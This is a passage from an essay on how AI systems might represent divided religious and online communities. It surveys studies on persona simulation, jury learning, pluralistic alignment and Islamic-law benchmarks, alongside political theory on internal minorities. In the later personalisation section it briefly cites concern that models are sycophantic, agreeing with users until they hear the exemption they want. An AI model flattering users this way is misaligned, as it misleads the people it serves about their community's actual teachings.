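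In a test of how closely the models' answers matched American political opinions, the public model resembled every political group less than Anthropic's version did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues suspect that it declined to answer more often because the public had asked for impartiality. Participants had agreed about how an AI should behave, which is different from agreeing about politics. Members of a divided community might likewise find it easier to agree on how their assistant should discuss soloing than on whether soloing is wrong.

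The high cut-off excluded any statement that one group loved and the other disliked, so the public constitution contained little about divisive subjects. This is sensible for finding common ground, but an assistant still has to say something when a user asks about a disputed question. If the constitution doesn't cover the question, the assistant's answer will come from the rest of its training.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, which is partly right. The smaller of the two groups could block a statement that it strongly opposed, so a bare majority was not enough. But a minority that Polis doesn't recognise as a group has much less protection. Suppose 50 of the 386 people in the smaller group rejected a statement that the other 336 supported, and 95 percent of the larger group agreed with it. The statement would score about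 0.83 and easily enter the constitution.

Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether the model obeys the principles, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of constitutions for AI, still described this as uninvestigated. The researchers included each principle separately and left the model to make the trade-offs when two conflict, so the public constitution could contain the kind of contradiction in the three climbers' votes.

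### Do models know how a community divides?

A developer with no survey might ask a language model to estimate what a community's members think. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tested how well models do this with 12,149 examples from 6,919 subreddits, dating from December 2020 to September 2025. Each example has a post and, on average, four replies to it. The models also get a short profile of the community, which GPT-4o wrote from popular posts and comments. There are four tasks:

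- Preference identification: choose the reply the community liked most.
- Preference distribution prediction: estimate how the community's support divides among the replies.
- Community identification: work out which community produced a given division of support.
- Community-consistent generation: write a reply that suits the community's views and style.

The second task is the most relevant to a community whose members disagree. Reddit shows a comment's net score but not how many upvotes and downvotes it received. Lin and Wei estimate both numbers from the net score and the percentage of upvotes on the original post. If a comment has a net score of 80, and 90 percent of the votes on the post are upvotes, applying that percentage to the comment gives 90 upvotes and 10 downvotes. They then adjust the estimates to reduce noise and convert the upvotes for the replies into shares that add up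 to 100 percent.

The paper uses entropy to measure how divided a community is. Entropy is zero when one reply has all the support and highest when the replies share it equally. The average was 1.54. The paper doesn't state the unit, but it must be bits, because the maximum for four replies is only 1.39 in nats, the other common unit. In bits, the maximum is 2, and a split of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent gives 1.57, so a typical example has a clear favourite and considerable support for other replies.

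This is a doubtful measure of disagreement. Readers can upvote several replies, so the shares don't represent separate camps. Using the post's percentage for every comment also hides the most contested ones. A comment with 500 upvotes and 490 downvotes has the same score as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes, so the estimate would treat them alike even though only the first divided the community.

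Even by this measure, the 17 models that Lin and Wei tested did poorly. DeepSeek-V3 was the best at choosing the community's favourite reply, but it was right only 40 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. When the models estimated how support was divided among all the replies, Grok-4 ranked the replies most accurately, but the correlation between its ranking and the real one was only 0.17.

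DeepSeek-R1's estimates were the closest to the actual shares overall, but its ranking was no better than chance and it identified the favourite only 10 percent of the time. It may often have predicted nearly equal shares, which are seldom far wrong but give almost no information about what the community prefers. A developer who tested only how close an assistant's percentages were could wrongly conclude that it understood the community.

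The models seemed much better at recognising communities, but GPT-4o was probably relying on the subject and wording of the replies. It picked the right community 84 percent of the time, and kept 92 percent of that accuracy when Lin and Wei hid the division of support. A model can easily match a post about belaying to a climbing forum, for example, without any information about what climbers disagree on.

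These models are now fairly old, and newer ones may do better. Giving the models raw conversations from the community helped more than giving them a summary. But accuracy was noticeably lower for subreddits with fewer subscribers, presumably because the training data includes less of their content. This makes the models least reliable for small forums that can't afford a survey, which have the most reason to use them.

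## Individual members and dissenting minorities

However carefully a developer counts opinions, some members will disagree with the result. An assistant that follows the majority or the leaders will tell these members that their own community is against them. They are an internal minority, meaning people whose views or interests differ from those that dominate their community. Such a minority can make up half the community or more, as women do in many congregations whose leaders are all men.

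### Minorities within minorities

Governments sometimes give a religious or ethnic minority authority over its own marriages, schools or membership, so that the surrounding majority can't impose its way of life. The people who already have power within the minority usually exercise that authority. The legal philosopher Leslie Green, in *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994), argued that the reasons for protecting a small group from a large one also apply to a smaller group inside it. On this view, a minority that claims rights against the state owes similar rights to its own dissenters.

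A developer who lets leaders approve an assistant's answers creates a milder version of the problem, since nobody has to obey a chatbot and leaders could already publish their views. But an approved assistant can repeat those views to thousands of members in private, and a teenager with doubts may never learn that other members have them too.

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a 2001 talk, the political theorist Susan Moller Okin applied this concern to women in traditional groups. Such groups tend to care a great deal about controlling marriage and divorce, because families pass on the culture. Women also have a lot at stake in these rules. If the state leaves family law to the group, and older men speak for the group, those men gain power over the women.

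One of Okin's cases is an Indian Muslim woman whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years of marriage. She was 73, and the divorce law for Muslims gave her no lasting support. India's Supreme Court ordered him to pay under a general law against leaving people destitute. Many Muslims objected to a court interpreting Muslim law, and in 1986 parliament passed a law that, as Okin reads it, ended divorced Muslim women's claim to support. In 2001, the Supreme Court interpreted the 1986 law more generously, requiring husbands to make fair provision for a former wife's future. The woman's case was also a dispute between two Muslims, though parliament treated it as a conflict between Muslims and the state. Deferring to the community's spokesmen therefore meant siding with the husband.

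Okin concluded that anyone who claims rights for a group should first consult its women, and that a group seeking official recognition should at least make marriage and divorce equal. In *Susan Okin Responds*, she adds that younger women need to be heard separately. Older women may owe their standing partly to having raised their daughters under the traditional rules, which gives them a reason to defend those rules.

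### Objections to Okin

The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, agrees with Okin about forced marriage and other clear abuses but thinks inequality is often hard to judge from outside. Some societies treat women as inferior when they are young but revere them as grandmothers. He finds it patronising to assume that women who accept such arrangements are victims of indoctrination, although he admits that they often are. He also expects outside pressure to backfire, because a community that feels under attack may unite against its critics and put off reforms it would otherwise have made.

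Homi Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, writes that Okin's proposal to hear younger women separately "smacks just a little of 'divide and rule'", and that she overlooks debates minority intellectuals and activists are already having. Okin replies that local feminists are exactly the people she wants to hear. Saskia Sassen, in *Culture Beyond Gender*, points out that both men and women in a minority may feel oppressed by the wider society. Reducing that oppression could weaken the demand for group rights.

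Most of this argument is about what a state may demand before it grants rights. A developer has an easier job, since it can ask women and younger members for their views without requiring anyone to reform. But Bhabha's objection still applies, because a secular developer who seeks out dissenters may choose the ones whose views are closest to its own.

The headscarf is a good example. Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear it, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wanted to be treated. Okin says that some young women see it as a positive statement of identity and others as something their families impose. An assistant that gave only one of these explanations would misrepresent many Muslim women.

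### Is freedom to leave enough?

In Parekh's summary, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks communities may keep their own rules as long as they let dissenting members leave. Leaving a community, or founding a rival one, over a disagreement is called exit. Kukathas argues from freedom of association that people may live together on any terms they accept, and that a community's authority rests on its members' willingness to stay. He concedes that members may lose a great deal by leaving, but denies that this makes them unfree. He also worries that a state powerful enough to correct every community would be more dangerous than the communities.

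Someone who leaves a family faith can lose a marriage, a home and contact with their parents. In some cases, leaving doesn't even end the faith's authority over them. Okin explains that Orthodox law governs marriage and divorce for all Jews in Israel, including secular ones, unless they marry abroad. A wife whose husband refuses her a bill of divorce, called a *get*, cannot remarry, even if she gives up her religion, and any children she has with another man are not allowed to marry within Judaism. Her husband, however, can father legitimate children with someone else and sometimes get a court's permission to remarry. Kukathas could fairly reply that the state is at fault for enforcing religious law, which his theory would not allow.

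That reply doesn't refute Okin's more general point. She borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people who can leave more easily have more influence if they stay. A husband who can easily leave a marriage can get his way in it more often than a wife who would be left with nothing. Similarly, church leaders have less reason to listen to members who can't easily leave. The right to exit therefore gives the least protection to these more dependent members, although they need it most.

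Kukathas might answer that parents who stop speaking to a daughter who has left their church are using their own freedom of association. That may mean they haven't violated her rights, but her sister, who stayed to avoid the same treatment, doesn't necessarily agree with the church.

### When a rival community is a real alternative

Leaving a forum is usually much easier. For *No Community Can Do Everything*, TeBlunthuis, Kiene and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people (the paper's table lists 21) who took part in several similar subreddits, to learn why people would discuss the same subject in several places. They chose nine groups of subreddits on subjects such as painting, drag and rock climbing.

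Participants wanted particular kinds of content, the company of similar people, and a large audience. A single community can rarely provide all three. As a forum grows, specialist discussions get lost among newcomers' posts and members stop recognising one another. Strict rules keep posts on topic but limit the chat through which people become friends.

Starting a subreddit is easy, so people who dislike one forum's rules often create another. Fans of the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* can't reveal results on the main subreddit, which had about 440,000 subscribers at the time of the study, but they can on another, which had 69,000. The main climbing subreddit, which had 936,000 subscribers, welcomes newcomers. Experienced climbers who are tired of photographs from indoor gyms can mock them on r/climbingcirclejerk, which had 45,000. People can belong to both forums in each pair, and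 only one interviewee described real conflict or competition between communities.

A rival forum therefore suits dissenters who want different rules or like-minded company, but it does little for those who want to change what happens in the original forum. A climber who believes that photographs of soloing are getting beginners killed could start a forum that bans such photographs, but beginners would still see them on the old one. Even a large rival, such as the one that split from r/antiwork, doesn't give its members a say over the forum they left.

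Exit can also weaken the remaining dissenters. Hirschman warned that the people who care most about a problem may be the first to leave, taking with them the complaints that could have led to a solution. If the ten climbers most worried about soloing move to a new forum, the old one will have fewer people to argue for a ban.

The interviews provide little evidence about harder cases. TeBlunthuis and colleagues spoke to very active members of interest-based communities and avoided fringe politics. They didn't interview people who belonged to only one subreddit, or measure what members lose by leaving. Someone who has relied on the same support group for ten years may find it very hard to replace, and Sandra Lovelace could not replace Tobique at all.

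The study also suggests that developers can easily find disagreements that have moved elsewhere by reading a community's spin-offs. An assistant trained only on the main climbing subreddit would learn that climbers welcome newcomers, but would miss the mockery on a spin-off subreddit, some of which may come from the same people.

### Dividing authority

In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar objects to the exit argument because it forces people to choose between their rights and their culture, when they may reasonably want both. She proposes dividing authority so that neither the group nor the state has complete control over a dispute. In a divorce, for example, a religious court could decide whether the marriage is over, while a state court decides who gets the house. If one authority fails to help, members should have clearly defined opportunities to turn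 to the other. Shachar hopes this would encourage leaders to reform, since they would otherwise lose influence over their members.

Authority over divorce doesn't always divide neatly between the state and the religious community. Okin notes that women and their families are often extorted in return for a *get*, a Jewish religious divorce. If a state court awards a wife the house, her husband can refuse the *get* until she gives the house back. Shachar's option of turning to the other authority is meant for cases like this, but the state can't issue a *get*. Relatives may also punish a woman for going to the state court at all.

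Dividing authority is easier for an assistant, because it only has to keep different kinds of answers separate. A church's governing body could approve the assistant's statements of official doctrine but have no say over its answers about what members believe, civil law or how to leave the church. A woman could then ask the same assistant what her church teaches about divorce and what she is legally entitled to, without the first answer limiting the second.

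### Asking a model to answer as a member

A developer who can't consult an internal minority might have a model imitate one by telling it to "answer as a Catholic woman", for example. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested how well this works. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves. Others answered as a member of a group they didn't belong to, such as a White person imitating a Black person.

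The researchers then gave the questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two smaller open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. They told each model to answer from the perspective of someone with a given identity and collected 100 answers per identity. The questions covered what it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society, the person's views on political issues such as immigration, and whether certain messages were offensive. Both people and models gave free-text answers.

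Wang and colleagues used six measures of similarity to test whether the models sounded more like members or outsiders. The measures were based on wording, meaning and the position each answer took on a five-point scale. For one measure, they checked whether a model's answer was closer to the nearest answer from a member or to the nearest outsider's imitation.

Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity on the question about life in America. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, the same was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. The questions about offensive messages showed no such pattern. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration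 as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

The models' answers also varied less than members' answers for nearly every identity and measure, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. In 100 answers, the two GPT models typically used only three of the scale's five points. Answers written as a non-binary person often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as if everyone in the group had the same experience. One real participant, by contrast, used both "he" and "they" and called the subject complicated.

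The study by Wang and colleagues did not cover any religions or forums, and its models date from 2023. In many cases, the members' answers and the outsiders' imitations did not differ significantly, so it may not mean much that a model's answers were closer to one than the other. They expect the problems to persist in newer models trained in the same way, but they base this on how training works and did not test it.

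### Why dissenters disappear

Part of the explanation is that writers rarely state which group they belong to. A Catholic writing about her parish seldom begins with "as a Catholic", whereas an outsider writing about Catholics has to use the word. A model therefore learns which words tend to follow a group's label partly from people outside the group. This could be a serious problem for a small faith that outsiders discuss more than its members do.

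Asking a model to "speak as a Catholic" also prompts it to make the group recognisable. Wang and colleagues found that the models they tested exaggerated the differences between identities, even more than people did when imitating one another. Dissenters, almost by definition, don't fit the usual picture of their group. If most text about Catholics and the priesthood describes a church that ordains only men, support for women priests will seem like a less typical Catholic answer, although most American Catholics in Pew's survey held that view.

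Wang and colleagues also blame the standard training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the more likely text. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the objective also penalises a model for overstating how common a majority view is. If 70 percent of the relevant text condemned soloing and 30 percent defended it, a perfectly trained model would defend it in about 30 of 100 answers. Later training to produce answers that people approve of can narrow the range of answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect this happened in the GPT models.

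A setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, can narrow the range further. In a simplified case with only two possible answers, a temperature of T changes the chance of the first answer from p to:

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

At a temperature of 1, the 70–30 split stays the same, but it becomes about 84–16 at 0.5 and about 97–3 at 0.25. Raising the temperature reverses the effect but makes the model less coherent. At 1.4, GPT-4 produced nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

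Even if a model expressed each view as often as climbers hold it, a newcomer who asked once would hear only one view. Seven newcomers in ten would hear that climbers condemn soloing and three would hear that they defend it, so none would learn that climbers disagree.

More specific instructions help somewhat. Names that suggest a particular race and gender, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought a model's answers closer to those of Black participants than the label "a Black man" did. But a model can't infer from a name that someone is a Catholic who wants women priests. In a separate test, detailed descriptions of imaginary people, including their pets and favourite meals, usually produced a wider range of answers than labels for race, gender or age. A developer could use such descriptions to find views worth asking about, but the answers can't show how many real members hold those views.

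### Choosing a jury

Another approach is to collect judgements from real people and keep track of who made them. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed a system that predicts how each individual would judge something new, then lets a developer choose whose predicted judgements count. They used it to identify toxic comments. It works as follows:

1. Collect ratings along with information about the raters. The researchers used a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five ratings for each comment.
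2. Train a model to predict each person's rating of a new comment from the text, the person's previous ratings, and characteristics such as age, race and politics.
3. Choose a jury, usually of 12, by deciding what kind of person should fill each seat.
4. Randomly select people from the dataset who fit those seats, predict their ratings and take the average.
5. Repeat this with 100 juries of the same composition and use the median result, so that one unusual jury can't decide the outcome.
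6. Show how the jurors differed and find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

Suppose the climbing forum uses this system for photographs of soloing and removes any photograph with an average rating of 1 or more. For one photograph, the model predicts an average rating of 0.5 from outdoor climbers and 2.1 from indoor climbers. A jury of nine outdoor climbers and three indoor climbers would give it an average of 0.9, so it would stay. Replacing one outdoor climber with an indoor climber would raise the average to 1.03, and the photograph would be removed. An ordinary model's output would not show that the decision depended on a single seat.

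On the five-point scale, the predictions missed individual ratings by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that does not account for who is judging. A version that used people's characteristics but not their individual rating histories missed by 0.81. More than two-thirds of the improvement thus came from the rating histories rather than the characteristics. This is a good reason not to treat "what women think" or "what young members think" as a substitute for what a particular member thinks.

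The standard model predicted Black raters' judgements especially poorly, with an average error of 1.12. Jury learning reduced this to 0.65, close to its error for everyone else.

Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's raters, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Using these juries changed about 14 percent of decisions, mostly on comments that raters disagreed about more than usual. The study does not show that a community's members would prefer the new decisions.

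### Limits of the jury

Jury learning makes clear whose judgement counts, but somebody still has to choose the jury. Gordon and colleagues leave this to the developer and acknowledge that a developer could exclude a relevant group, deliberately or by accident. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting people try out alternatives. In one of their imagined examples, the founder of a social network invites its members to agree on a jury. A divided community would probably find that difficult, since a faction that expects to lose with the proposed jury will ask for more seats.

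Unlike members of a real jury, the jurors never meet, hear arguments or change their minds. Someone who rated 20 comments years ago may now help decide thousands of cases without knowing it, which would make them another of Salkin's unwitting representatives. Choosing jurors also requires private information. A church that wanted gay members on its juries would have to record which raters were gay, and some of them might have good reasons not to tell the church.

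The system still produces a single verdict, so a dissenting juror can lose every time. It helps dissenters mainly by showing the developer that they lost and by how much. It was also built to classify comments, whereas an assistant has to write answers.

Poddar and colleagues later adapted the idea of modelling individuals to the training of language models. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) replaces an answer's single score, u(a), with a score that depends on the person, u(a, z), where z is a set of numbers the system estimates from a few of that person's choices between answers. In the earlier example with three replies about soloing, training on everyone's choices together favoured reply B for all 100 members. With accurate personal scores, the 60 members who thought nobody should solo would get reply A, and the other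 40 would get B.

### A separate answer for each member

Personalisation of this kind removes the need for a jury, because each member's own preferences decide the answer. Letting members write their own instructions is simpler. A climber could tell the forum's assistant that she has 20 years of experience and doesn't want safety lectures. A Muslim could ask for rulings from the Shafi'i school. Audrey Tang, a former Taiwanese minister, told Mint that people should be able to "customise the models they already use", which she thinks would prevent mainstream models from flattening beliefs.

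Waleed Kadous, who developed Ansari, an assistant for Muslims, worries about the opposite danger. He told Mint that models are often "sycophantic and focus on the user, not their community", and that believers may drift towards "more individualised" practice as a result. His concern is plausible, since training on people's approval can teach a model to agree with them. A believer who finds fasting difficult could keep asking until the assistant suggested an exemption, whereas an imam who knew him might see that he was looking for an excuse. Mint reports no measurements of this drift, so it is hard to say how common it is.

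Some of what Kadous fears happened before chatbots. As Mint points out, the printing press gave many more people access to the Bible and helped spread new interpretations despite the clergy's objections. But readers of the same printed Bible could at least argue about the same words. If an assistant gives every believer a different account of what Islam requires, two friends may not realise they received different advice.

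Personalisation does the most damage when it changes how an assistant describes the community. An assistant can reasonably give a Shafi'i Muslim the Shafi'i ruling, because Sunni Muslims widely recognise that school. It can also leave out the safety lecture for an experienced climber. But what the Catholic Church teaches and what its members think don't depend on who is asking, so an assistant shouldn't tell a Catholic who supports women priests that the church allows them, or tell one who opposes them that hardly any Catholics disagree.

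Newcomers pose another difficulty. They have no history from which to estimate their preferences, and they may be asking because they haven't formed a view. If a newcomer wants to know what the climbing forum thinks of soloing, an assistant doesn't help him by guessing what he already thinks.

Still, a member may need an answer that the community's leaders would refuse to give. If the 73-year-old woman in Okin's example had asked an assistant whether her husband had to support her, and it had deferred to the spokesmen who opposed the court's ruling, it would have said no. She also needed to know that the general law against destitution might help her. A wife whose husband is withholding a *get* may want advice that her rabbi disapproves of, and a teenager who is thinking of leaving a strict church may need to know where he could live. These people are asking for help with their own lives,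 and it would be wrong to refuse it for the sake of the community's unity.

Members also need to be able to ask questions in private. It would be risky for a member to admit doubts to a chatbot that requires contact details first, as the Redeemed Christian Church of God's did. A community's assistant could let people ask sensitive questions anonymously, and its developer could refuse to show leaders the conversations.

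However, private answers can't give dissenters influence. Fifty women in a congregation might each ask the assistant about the same unfair rule and get useful advice, while each believes she is the only one who objects. Kadous's worry about individualised practice applies to these women too, because they would have a better chance of changing the rule if they knew about one another.

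## Presenting the disagreement instead of settling it

An assistant can report the positions a community's members hold and say who holds each one, so its developer doesn't have to choose one source of authority and answer in its name. The assistant can then leave the choice to the user or suggest a person to ask. If fifty women separately ask a congregation's assistant about the same unfair rule, it could tell each of them that other members object too. Some religious communities have long kept contradictory rulings side by side, and their experience shows both how this can work and what people then fight about.

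### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model could respond to disagreement:

- An Overton-pluralistic model answers a question x with W(x), the set of all reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it.
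- A steerably pluralistic model takes a question x and a chosen perspective a, such as a school of thought, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects a.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. In plain notation, P(model answers y, given x) ≈ P(a member of the population answers y, given x).

Suppose a man's mother has died and been buried abroad. He asks his mosque's assistant whether the congregation should say the funeral prayer for her in her absence. The four main Sunni schools of law disagree about this. In his congregation, 60 percent follow the Hanafi school and 40 percent the Shafi'i.

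An Overton-pluralistic assistant might answer: "Hanafi and Maliki jurists hold that Islam does not prescribe this prayer. The Prophet once prayed for an absent ruler, but they consider that a special privilege of his. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists hold that Islam does prescribe the prayer, and say that anyone who claims a special privilege needs evidence. Your imam can tell you what this mosque does."

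If the man had told a steerable assistant that he follows the Shafi'i school, it would have answered, "Yes. The Shafi'i school prescribes the funeral prayer for someone who is absent."

A distributional assistant would answer "no" in about 60 of every 100 conversations and "yes" in the rest. The man might hear that there should be no prayer, while his sister, asking the same evening, hears that there should. This would help a researcher simulate a survey, but it wouldn't help a grieving family.

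For a divided community, the most useful design is probably to present the range of views first, then answer from one perspective if the user picks it. Someone still has to decide which views belong in the range. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, and keeping those with enough support, but they don't specify how much support is enough. They also allow top-down restrictions, for example for safety. Someone must also decide which perspectives to offer the user, and a broad label such as "Muslim" would leave the question about the prayer unanswered.

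### How well models do it

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that each kind of pluralism needs its own evidence. A steered model may change its answer when the user names a different school and still get that school's position wrong.

A model may also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one field, the models' final answers were about equally accurate, even though their decision processes differed greatly in how well they matched the policy. Similarly, a model that knew only Hanafi law would give the correct Maliki answer about the funeral prayer, because the two schools agree on it.

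There is less evidence about presenting the whole range of views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a suggestion that ordinary training is compatible with this aim, because longer answers typically include a few perspectives. But those perspectives may not include the dissenter's. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, consulted several community-specific models and used another model to combine their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes training a single small model to present the range by itself.

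The CommunityBench test on Reddit showed that models do badly at matching the spread of opinion in particular communities. Sorensen and colleagues also found early evidence that standard alignment training makes models worse at reflecting the range of views in a population and how common each view is.

### A test on Islamic law

Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, tested whether models could give the ruling of a named Sunni school and would decline to answer when unsure. They took 120 questions on subjects such as prayer, fasting and divorce from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law, including the one about the funeral prayer. Covering four schools in two languages produced 960 question-and-answer pairs.

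GPT-4o graded each answer as fully correct, partly correct or wrong. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers from the best three of the six models.

| Model | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki | All, in English | All, in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 49% | 41% | 37% | 46% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 42% | 36% | 34% | 41% | 26% |
| Fanar | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% | 37% | 28% |

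The figures for individual schools are for English. A Maliki who relied on GPT-4o would get a fully correct answer much less often than a Hanafi, and neither could tell. The gap between the schools with the highest and lowest scores was 19 points for GPT-4o and 16 for Gemini, although Atif and colleagues write that Gemini didn't share the disparity. They suspect that the web contains more Hanafi material. They also know the Hanafi school best and corrected several of its entries, so uncorrected errors in the answer key may have lowered the other schools' scores.

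The models probably did somewhat better than the table suggests, since answers could lose marks for adding relevant information that nobody had asked for. But GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own. All six models are now old, and newer ones may answer questions about the schools more accurately.

To test whether models would decline to answer when unsure, the researchers told them to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail". The test used 48 questions in each language. In English, GPT-4o never declined and got about 45 percent wrong. In Arabic, Gemini declined 90 percent of the time, answered 9 percent correctly and got 1 percent wrong. That is safe but not very helpful. Gemini could probably have answered some of the questions it declined, because it had given fully correct answers to 26 percent of the Arabic questions in the main test.

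A stricter prompt added that the user would be imprisoned and fined for any mistake. With that prompt, Fanar, an Arabic–English model, declined 84 percent of the Arabic questions but only 4 percent of the English ones. It had declined 25 percent of the English questions with the milder prompt. How often the models declined evidently depended heavily on language and wording, so a developer can't assume that an instruction to refer difficult questions to a scholar will work.

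### Which schools count, and who may rule

An assistant that lists the schools' positions needs to know which schools to include. In the early 2000s, King Abdullah II of Jordan asked 24 senior scholars to say who counts as a Muslim, whether anyone may declare another person an apostate, and who may issue fatwas. In July 2005, 200 scholars from 50 countries met in Amman and agreed unanimously on three points, according to RISSC's *Amman Message*.

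The text on the Amman Message website recognises eight schools of law. Four are Sunni (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), two are Shia (Ja'fari and Zaydi), and the other two are Ibadi and Zahiri. It forbids declaring a follower of any of them an apostate. It also says that the schools agree on the fundamentals of the religion, and that disagreement about secondary matters "is a mercy". The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Islam and the One Ummah* takes much the same position.

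Despite this tolerance, only someone with the qualifications the relevant school requires may issue a fatwa. That person must follow an established method, and nobody may found a new school. Atif and colleagues distinguish a school's settled rulings from fatwas, which apply the law to someone's circumstances. By that distinction, an assistant may tell the bereaved man what each school holds, but it should send him to a scholar if he asks what his family should do given a dispute among his brothers.

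The list leaves some questions about membership open. The scholars protected followers of "true Salafi thought" and "real" Sufism, but somebody has to judge which Salafis and Sufis those are. They also protected any group that accepts the pillars of Islam and does not deny a self-evident tenet. Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, but Pakistan's constitution classifies them as non-Muslims because of their beliefs about prophethood. The text doesn't mention Ahmadis, so a developer who relied on it would still have to decide whether to include them.

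### Six votes out of twenty-five

Conservative Judaism, which treats Jewish law as binding but open to development, has a formal procedure for approving opinions that contradict each other. Its Committee on Jewish Law and Standards has 25 voting rabbis, and a written opinion needs only six votes to become an official position, according to the Rabbinical Assembly's *Committee on Jewish Law & Standards*. Committee members can attach dissents, which have no official status. Each local rabbi considers the approved opinions and decides for the congregation.

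On 6 December 2006, the committee voted on five papers about homosexuality. The main practical questions were whether the movement's seminaries could ordain gay rabbis and whether rabbis could perform commitment ceremonies for same-sex couples.

- Dorff, Nevins and Reisner (2006), in *Homosexuality, Human Dignity & Halakhah*, permitted both, while keeping a ban on anal sex between men. The vote was 13 in favour and 12 against.
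- Roth (2006), in *Homosexuality Revisited*, upheld the existing ban on both. The vote was 13 in favour and 8 against, with 4 abstentions.
- Levy (2006), in *Same-Sex Attraction and Halakhah*, addressed how rabbis and institutions should deal with people attracted to the same sex. The vote was 6 in favour and 8 against, with 11 abstentions.
- Two further papers would have removed every special restriction on gay sex. Each got seven votes, and neither passed.

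The committee had officially approved both a ban and its repeal. Two majorities of 13 were possible because one rabbi, Adam Kligfeld, voted for both papers. He explained that he takes seriously the Talmudic idea that two conflicting opinions can both be legitimate, as quoted in My Jewish Learning's *Conservative Rabbis Explain Themselves* (2006). The four who abstained on Roth's paper, which kept the ban, had all voted for the permissive one. A developer who sorted these rabbis into two factions would misdescribe at least five of them.

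A rabbi, congregation or seminary could now follow either paper. An accurate assistant would have told a gay student that one of the movement's official opinions permitted his ordination and another forbade it, and that he should ask each seminary which it followed. The University of Judaism's rabbinical school in Los Angeles announced almost immediately that it would ordain gay rabbis, according to Jewish Journal's *Why the Conservative movement endorsed gays*.

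Tucker (1993), in *A Principled Defense of the Current Structure and Status of the CJLS*, gave a religious argument for this arrangement. In his reading of the rabbinic tradition, God left religious truth indeterminate, and debate followed by a vote is people's best way to approach it. A majority can therefore be wrong, and a rabbi who has studied the question may disagree. Requiring six votes ensures that an official opinion is more than one person's view. He also borrowed a practical argument from the legal scholar Robert Cover, who thought many centres of authority make people more likely to try a new idea and less likely to adopt it everywhere at once.

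This freedom has limits. Conservative rabbis may not perform interfaith marriages, for example, whatever they think of the arguments. The choice also belongs to rabbis rather than members. A gay couple whose rabbi followed Roth's paper could read the permissive paper, but would have had to find another rabbi for a ceremony.

### The dispute over the list

Someone has to decide which positions to list and how to describe them. Factions that would have fought over the answer can fight over those decisions instead, so listing the positions may not solve anything.

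The seven-vote papers are a good example. They had more support than Levy's, which passed with six, but a majority of the committee had classified them as amendments to Jewish law instead of interpretations, and amendments needed 13 votes. Tucker, who had defended the six-vote rule in 1993, was an author of one of them.

The dispute over this classification began before the vote. In June 2005, the Rabbinical Assembly's executive council had set the threshold for amendments at 20 votes and allowed a majority of the committee to classify a paper over its authors' objections, according to The Forward's *Gay Issues Roil Rabbis In Advance Of Parley*. The committee had wanted a threshold of 13 and wanted authors to classify their own papers. Elliot Dorff objected that a majority could now call any opinion an amendment. He also told the newspaper that an attempt to reclassify his paper had failed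 behind the scenes. Reclassification would have defeated his paper under the 20-vote rule, but not under the 13-vote rule in force that December.

Roth resigned from the committee with three colleagues even though his own opinion was now official, according to JTA's *What the Conservative rulings on homosexuality really mean*. His deeper complaint, which he made in *Why I quit the Conservative law committee*, was that the permissive paper lay outside the framework of Jewish law. Before the vote, Dorff had said that the movement had learned to "live and let live". Roth answered that this "implies that both positions are equal", as JTA reported. For someone who thinks a position is illegitimate, including it in a list already decides the most important question, whether it belongs there, against him.

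An assistant has an advantage over the committee because it can report that people hold a position without declaring it valid. Roth could hardly deny that 13 members of the committee had voted for the permissive paper. People can usually agree more easily on whether a view exists and how many hold it than on whether it is right. But the assistant still can't mention everything, and three replies to the objection need testing.

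### A low threshold for inclusion

A low threshold makes the decision about the list less important, because most serious views will get in. The committee's threshold is six votes out of 25, or 24 percent. Repealing an approved opinion takes 20 votes, so any six members can block a repeal.

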